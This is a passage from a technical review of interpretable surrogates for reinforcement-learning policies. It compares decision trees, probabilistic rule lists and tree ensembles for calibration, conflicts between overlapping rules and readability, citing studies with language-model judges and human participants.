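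Training, calibration and test data should come from different episodes. If neighbouring states are split between these sets, the test results will look better than they should. The exchangeability condition also fails for consecutive states. Choosing one state at random from each episode restores it, provided the policy and environment stay the same. The guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen state from a new episode.

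Policies also have an advantage over most classifiers, because one can record more episodes in a simulator. After choosing the rules, one can run the policy again and count its actions under each rule in the new data, which removes the selection bias without a correction. If the policy's probabilities are available, averaging π(a|s) over the new states is more precise than counting actions.

Letting the surrogate act creates another difficulty, because a rule's probability is an average over the states visited, and those depend on whether the policy or the surrogate is in control. Suppose a rule covers two kinds of state, and the policy pushes left with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. If the policy visits both equally often, the calibrated probability is 60%. If the surrogate takes control and spends three quarters of its time in the second kind, the correct average is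 45%, so the rule is no longer calibrated even though the policy has not changed.

If the surrogate only explains a policy that stays in use, the calibration states should therefore come from the policy's own episodes. If the surrogate will replace the policy, the probabilities should be recalculated by running the surrogate and querying the original policy in the states it reaches, as in DAgger. The new probabilities change the surrogate's behaviour, so this may take several rounds. Splitting the rule is a more durable fix, because a rule that covers only one kind of state keeps the same probability however often that kind of state occurs.

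### When several rules apply

Every state reaches exactly one leaf of a decision tree, but in other rule sets a state can satisfy several rules. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) gives an example with two rules about flight delays. One gives a 72% chance of delay for flights in winter snow, and the other gives 35% for evening departures from large airports. A flight that leaves a large airport on a snowy December evening satisfies both.

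When several rules apply, an ordered list uses the one that comes first. If the snow rule comes first, the airport rule means "IF it is an evening departure from a large airport AND it is not snowing in winter". A reader who looks at the airport rule alone will miss the extra condition. Using the most accurate rule instead of the first one also adds hidden conditions, and the order is then even harder to see.

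Yang and van Leeuwen instead use the frequency among all cases that satisfy at least one of the rules. Suppose 72 of 100 flights under the snow rule were late, as were 105 of 300 under the airport rule, and 12 of the 20 flights under both. The methods then give quite different answers for the snowy evening flight:

| Method | Chance of delay |
|---|---|
| First rule in the list | 72% or 35% |
| Average of the two rules | 54% |
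| Flights that satisfy at least one rule | 165/380 = 43% |
| Flights that satisfy both rules | 12/20 = 60% |

The last row is the most direct estimate if there are enough such flights, but using it amounts to adding a third rule. The 43% is a poor estimate for this flight. Yang and van Leeuwen's approach helps during training. They prove that overlapping rules with different probabilities increase the expected loss, so the algorithm tends to select rules whose probabilities agree where they overlap. Each rule's probability can then be read without reference to the other rules.

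Averaging can improve predictions too. When Sulzmann and Fürnkranz combined rule sets from 100 bootstrap samples, averaging all the applicable rules ranked cases slightly better than using the best rule from each set. For random forests, Obregon found that averaging reduced log-loss from 1.70 to 1.42 with unchanged RuleCOSI+ rules, but only from 0.456 to 0.447 with RCProb's rules. With averaging, however, no single rule explains the prediction. In the random-forest experiments, cases that matched at least one of RCProb's rules matched about five on average.

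Conflicts are especially common when a method builds the rules for each class separately. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) uses local explanations, such as LIME's, to identify which features matter for each prediction. For each class, it finds sets of features that are often important together, draws boxes around the cases in that class, and selects a small number of boxes. Each box is a rule, such as "IF the angle is between 0.02 and 0.10 AND the angular velocity is between 0 and 0.5 THEN right". Boxes for different classes can overlap, in which case CFIRE uses the rule with the highest accuracy on the training data.

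Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, measured ambiguity, the share of cases to which rules for more than one class apply. They used 2,100 rule sets that describe 700 small neural networks trained on 14 classification tasks. Average ambiguity ranged from 2% to 88%, depending on the task and the local explanation method. Rules can conflict in most cases even when they score well against the networks' predictions. On a credit-risk dataset, one version had an F1 score of 0.87 against those predictions, but 79% of the cases had conflicting rules.

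To reduce the conflicts, they count how often each rule provides the prediction. They then remove the rules that do so least often, stopping when another removal would lower accuracy on the reference data by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0, they remove only rules that never provide the prediction. The table shows the average changes on test data for the three local explanation methods.

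| Local explanations | Tolerance | Number of rules | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0 | −15.5% | −20.6% |
| LIME | 0 | −7.6% | −9.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | −4.6% | −5.4% |
| KernelSHAP | 5% | −45.4% | −47.0% |
| LIME | 5% | −36.6% | −31.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 5% | −31.1% | −32.3% |

The average F1 score on test data changed by less than 0.1% in every row. Pruning left some conflicts, and on one artificial dataset 30% to 50% of the cases were still ambiguous. Müller and colleagues suggest that some tasks produce overlapping rules.

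For a stochastic policy, overlap between rules can also be correct. If a policy pushes left 60% of the time in some region and the labels are its sampled actions, boxes for left and right should both cover that region. Pruning would tend to remove the box for right, because the policy chooses right less often, and the remaining rule would describe the policy as always pushing left. Checking the action frequencies in the overlap before pruning can prevent this error. If the actions are mixed and further splits do not separate them, a single rule that states both probabilities can replace the two conflicting ones.

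## What a reader can follow, and at what cost

Surrogate ensembles and probabilistic rules both give people more to read than a single tree with one action per leaf. Whether people can handle the extra material depends on their task.

### Three reading tasks

Tracing one decision means working out by hand what the surrogate does in a given state. A person needs only the surrogate and the state's features, and there is one right answer.

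Predicting the policy's action in a new state is harder, because the surrogate may be wrong there. Suppose a person traces a tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree matches the policy in 78% of states, as one of the LunarLander trees did. If the errors are independent, the person will trace the tree correctly and reach the policy's action only about 70% of the time. If the policy is stochastic, the person has to predict the probability of each action. The person also has to judge whether the new state resembles the recorded ones, because explanations are meaningful only where the surrogate is accurate, as *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* points out.

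Checking the whole policy means answering a question that covers every state, such as whether the surrogate ever pushes left while the pole is falling to the right. To answer it, a person has to examine every rule that could apply, even those that rarely do.

A surrogate can suit one task but not another. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's argument that a very deep tree can be harder to read in full than a compact neural network. Following one decision through the tree is still quick, because it involves only one path.

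### How much there is to read

Suppose five trees imitate a cart-pole policy, and each tree has seven tests, arranged in three levels, and eight leaves. The effort of reading them depends on how one combines them.

If the surrogate averages the trees, a person can trace one decision by making 15 comparisons and averaging five answers. Checking the whole policy is much harder because each tree can end in any of eight leaves, which gives up to 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations, each with its own average. A single tree that gave the same output could need 15 levels, because one would have to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on.

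Many of these combinations are impossible, since no state has an angle both above 0.1 and below 0. The 35 tests divide cart-pole's four-dimensional state space into at most 10 × 10 × 10 × 9 = 9,000 boxes. For a task with eight features, such as LunarLander, the corresponding limit is too high to rule anything out.

A hard-gated mixture of the same trees requires five linear scores and three comparisons. The scores are the laborious part. A linear policy for Mountain Car that Kohler and colleagues print has the same form as a gate with three members. It computes a score for each action from the car's position x and velocity v, then takes the action with the highest score:

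- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- Do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

At x = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. Computing the scores takes six multiplications, and the gate for five cart-pole trees would take 20. But the mixture is easier to check as a whole, because a person can examine its trees one at a time. It has 40 leaves, and each leaf determines the action by itself wherever its tree has the highest score. A gate can also make the trees smaller, as when MoËT's 3-node mixture replaced a 21-node tree in the grid world. With a soft gate, a person can't check each tree separately, because every tree contributes to every decision.

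To follow a probabilistic rule list, a person reads the rule that applies and confirms that every earlier rule fails. Suppose each rule has three conditions and the eighth rule applies. One failed condition excludes a rule, so the first seven rules take 7 to 21 checks, depending on how soon the person finds each failure. The eighth rule's three conditions bring the total to 10 to 24, which may be more than the 15 comparisons for the averaged trees. Shorter lists, such as those RCProb produces, therefore save effort even if their rules are somewhat longer. Neural DNF-MT's rules can be read in any order, but their number can double with each additional conjunction.

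The table compares these forms. Its first row is a single tree of the same depth, and the fourth row covers surrogates that a person compares but does not combine.

| Form | What a person reads for one decision | Are there probabilities? | Fidelity that one can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree with an action in each leaf | 3 comparisons | No | Action fidelity |
| Five trees, averaged | 15 comparisons and an average | Yes, but they can mix randomness with disagreement | Action and distribution fidelity of the average |
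| Five trees, hard gate | 5 scores and 3 comparisons | Only if the leaves contain them | Action fidelity, overall and for each tree; distribution fidelity if there are probabilities |
| Five trees, side by side | 15 comparisons and five separate answers | Only if the leaves contain them | The same for each tree, plus disagreement between trees |
| Probabilistic rule list | The rule that applies and the failure of earlier rules | Yes | Action and distribution fidelity, plus the calibration of each rule |

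### Run time and program size

Kohler and colleagues propose two measures of readability that do not require human participants. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

These measures are meaningful only if all the programs are written in the same way. A linear policy may be a single library call, which hides the arithmetic and runs quickly whatever the policy's size. Kohler and colleagues therefore convert every policy into plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison written out, as in the Mountain Car example. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

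They applied the method to about 40,000 surrogates of trained networks. The surrogates were linear policies, ordinary trees, trees with slanted boundaries, and small neural networks. When readability was measured by run time, ordinary trees were more readable than neural networks, which agrees with earlier studies of human users. The networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when the measure was program size.

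No type of surrogate gave the best balance between readability and return on every task. A small neural network was best on LunarLander and a tree was best on Pong. In a model that predicted the readability scores from task properties, the number of features in the state was the most important property, accounting for 81% of the total importance for run time and 36% for program size. None of the surrogates reached the target score on the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 features.

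Kohler and colleagues did not test ensembles, but they expect the method to work for combinations of trees and linear policies. Program size would not capture the main difference between averaging five trees and combining them in a hard-gated mixture. Both have the same 40 leaves, and the mixture's program is longer because it also includes the gate. The mixture would therefore be rated harder to read, even though a person can check its trees separately without considering thousands of combinations.

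Run time would reflect the extra work of averaging five trees instead of using one. But it probably understates the effort a reader needs to follow a gate, because most people take longer to multiply two decimals than to compare them, while a computer does both at about the same speed.

Neither measure reflects much of the difficulty that probabilities add for a reader. Replacing "left" with "left 60%, right 40%" in a leaf adds a few bytes and almost no run time, but a person then has to decide what the 60% means.

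Kohler and colleagues also note that someone supervising an agent may have to reread its policy at every step. Over a 500-step cart-pole episode, the averaged trees would require 7,500 comparisons, and the hard-gated mixture 1,500 comparisons and 2,500 linear scores. Kohler and colleagues found that adding up run time over whole episodes did not change the trade-offs in their experiments.

### Parameter counts and language-model judges

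Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used their count of coefficients and conditions to compare ORCAID with ordinary trees, Cubist and RuleFit. ORCAID divides the state space with slanted boundaries and fits a linear formula for the action in each region. Cubist produces rules that each contain a linear formula. RuleFit takes rules from a collection of trees and adds up their weighted contributions. The table shows the results for Pendulum, in which the agent swings a rod upright and holds it there.

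| Surrogate | Return relative to the policy's | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ORCAID | 92% | 59 |
| Decision tree | 93% | 1,625 |
| Cubist | 95% | 250 |
| RuleFit | 60% | 43 |

The ORCAID surrogate is about 28 times smaller than the tree, which is a large advantage for someone checking the whole policy. For tracing one decision, the advantage is less obvious. The tree is ten levels deep, so a person makes at most ten simple comparisons. A smaller ORCAID surrogate for the same task has four regions and rescales its three features to run from 0 to 1. If x = 0.5, y = 0.5 and the angular velocity ω = 0.6, tracing it requires these steps:

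1. Check whether −0.24y − 0.97ω ≤ −0.60. The left side is −0.70, so the condition is true.
2. Check whether −0.19x − 0.41y − 0.89ω ≤ −0.87. The left side is −0.83, so the condition is false.
3. Apply the formula for that region, −1.11x − 1.04y − 1.41ω + 3.47, which gives a torque of 1.55.

That takes eight multiplications, two comparisons and some addition. Many people would find ten comparisons easier, but the formulas, unlike the tree's constant outputs, show how the torque varies with the state.

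The count also captures little of how the parts of an ensemble interact. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues calculate the size of an ordinary tree by adding the number of features and the depth for every leaf. A full tree of depth 3 for Mountain Car, which has two features, therefore has a size of 8 × (2 + 3) = 40. Five such trees would have a size of 200 whether one averaged them or read them side by side. RuleFit has the smallest size in the table, but a person tracing one of its decisions must check every rule and sum the contributions of those that apply.

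To supplement the count, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six large language models to act as control experts. Each judge received a description of the task and the text of two surrogates, labelled Model A and Model B, but no information about their returns. It answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including whether the regions made physical sense and how easy it would be to diagnose a failure, and then chose a winner.

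On Pendulum, the judges gave ORCAID an average of 4.0 and the decision tree 1.7. All six judges preferred ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks. They split evenly on the other two, simulated robots called Hopper and Half Cheetah, where the trees had slightly higher average scores.

These scores are partly another measure of size, because some of the questions are about whether a surrogate has too many regions or parameters. ORCAID was always Model A, so any bias towards the first model would have helped it. More importantly, the judges gave opinions about how easily a person could trace a decision, but no person tried to trace one. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a human study, and a comparison between human and machine judgments, to future work.

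The judges compared ORCAID only with single trees and Cubist's rules, and all the original policies were deterministic. Their scores are therefore not evidence about rules with action probabilities or about reading several surrogates together. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest adding a Gaussian distribution to each region's formula as a first step towards describing stochastic policies. A reader would then have to understand both an average and a spread for every action.

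### Tests with people

Qian and colleagues gave 50 people states from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree fitted to the PPO policy, and asked which action the tree would take. Each participant answered four such questions and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues also recorded the time taken.

This test measured how well participants could trace the tree. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, even where the tree differed from the policy, so a perfect score would not show that participants could predict the policy. Participants could compare feature 13 with a threshold, but they could not judge whether the comparison made sense in the game because the game's features have no obvious meaning. Their trust ratings may therefore reflect how easy the tree was to follow more than how well it described the policy.

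The participants may have used a different tree from the published one, because the published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree begins with a test on feature 13. The published tree is also pruned, like the one for LunarLander, so success with it would not show that people can follow the full tree that produced the reported scores.

The study does not show how people read probabilities either. One leaf of the published tree contains 76,141 recorded states, and the policy took action 7 in 99.7% of them, so the leaf is easy to summarise with one action. Testing whether participants understand a leaf split 60% to 40% would require a different question, such as how often they expect each action in ten visits to the same state. Everyone saw only one tree, so the study also cannot show whether a second, equally faithful tree would have made them more cautious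 or confused them.

Research on explanations in general gives some indication of what readers find hard to follow. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues (2018) in which 100 participants responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated variables, or contained more "cognitive chunks", which are concepts that an explanation introduces and then reuses. The review also covers a study by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which 25 participants formed better mental models of an AI system when it used fewer features, its errors were less random, and its decision boundary was simpler.

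Neither study examined trained agents' policies, but Narayanan and colleagues' results suggest that averaged trees are hard to read. Tracing a cart-pole decision through five trees takes 15 comparisons on only four features, so each feature appears almost four times on average, usually with a different threshold each time. Neural DNF-MT has a different problem, because its rules refer to conjunctions that a person must first look up and remember.

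Several surrogates can also be hard to interpret together, even when each is easy to read. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compared surrogates of Schelling's model, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. The surrogates fell into two groups that ranked the importance of the inputs differently. One group captured overall trends and treated local effects as noise, while the other picked up local patterns but overfitted. The paper concludes that, in most cases, the explanations described the surrogate rather than the simulation. Someone who read surrogates from both groups would still have to check the simulation to find out which account was right.

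### When an ensemble needs its own surrogate

If an ensemble is too complex to read, one can fit a simpler model to it, but this brings back the problems of a single surrogate. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (Acharva and Yener, 2026) does this for policies that choose which people to prioritise for a hypothetical health intervention. In one experiment, the intervention moves people out of obesity to reduce their risk of diabetes.

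The original model is a causal forest, a large collection of trees that estimates how much each person would benefit. Acharva and Yener trained a single tree with at most 12 leaves and a random forest of six trees as surrogates to imitate its estimates. Each policy ranks the 190 eligible people in the test data by estimated benefit and selects up to 133 (70%) of them.

Unlike the single tree, the six-tree forest does not give exact rules, so Acharva and Yener fitted a shallow tree to the forest's estimates and used its rules as an explanation. The forest continued to make the decisions. The shallow tree had an R² of 0.892, which means its squared error was 10.8% of the variance of the forest's estimates. The table shows three of its rules. The family-history score in these rules measures a person's inherited risk of diabetes.

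| Rule | Eligible people | Whom the forest selects |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 pregnancies and a family-history score above 0.745 | 20 | Everyone |
| Family-history score above 0.190 and up to 0.426 | 80 | Some people |
| Age up to 42 and a family-history score up to 0.190 | 19 | No one |

The middle rule covers 42% of the eligible people, and a reader cannot tell from it which of them the forest selects. R² can still be high, because it measures how close the estimates are, while selection depends on whether a person's estimate falls above or below the cutoff. A small error near the cutoff can change the decision.

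The same problem arises when the forest imitates the causal forest. The imitation's R² was 0.79, and the two forests ranked all eligible people fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but near the cutoff the correlation was −0.15. The reported overlap between their selections implies that they chose 116 of the same people and differed on the other 17. The shallow tree's R² of 0.892 measures only how closely it matches the first forest, which is itself an imperfect imitation of the causal forest.

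In this experiment, the forest was harder to read than the single tree and had little advantage over it. The single tree's selection shared 114 people with the causal forest's, two fewer than the forest's selection did. The single tree's estimated health outcomes were slightly better than the forest's, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Using the single tree as the policy would have given people exact rules with almost no loss in performance.

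In an experiment on high blood glucose, two similar percentages mean different things, and a reader could easily confuse them. In one leaf of the single tree, the policy selects 42.9% of 21 eligible people. All 21 have the same estimated benefit and there are not enough places for everyone, so the policy selects at random, giving each person a 42.9% chance. In one region of the shallow tree that explains the forest, the forest selects 47.4% of 19 people. The shallow tree groups these people together although their estimates differ, and the forest selects those above the cutoff, so 47.4% is the share of the group selected rather than each person's chance.
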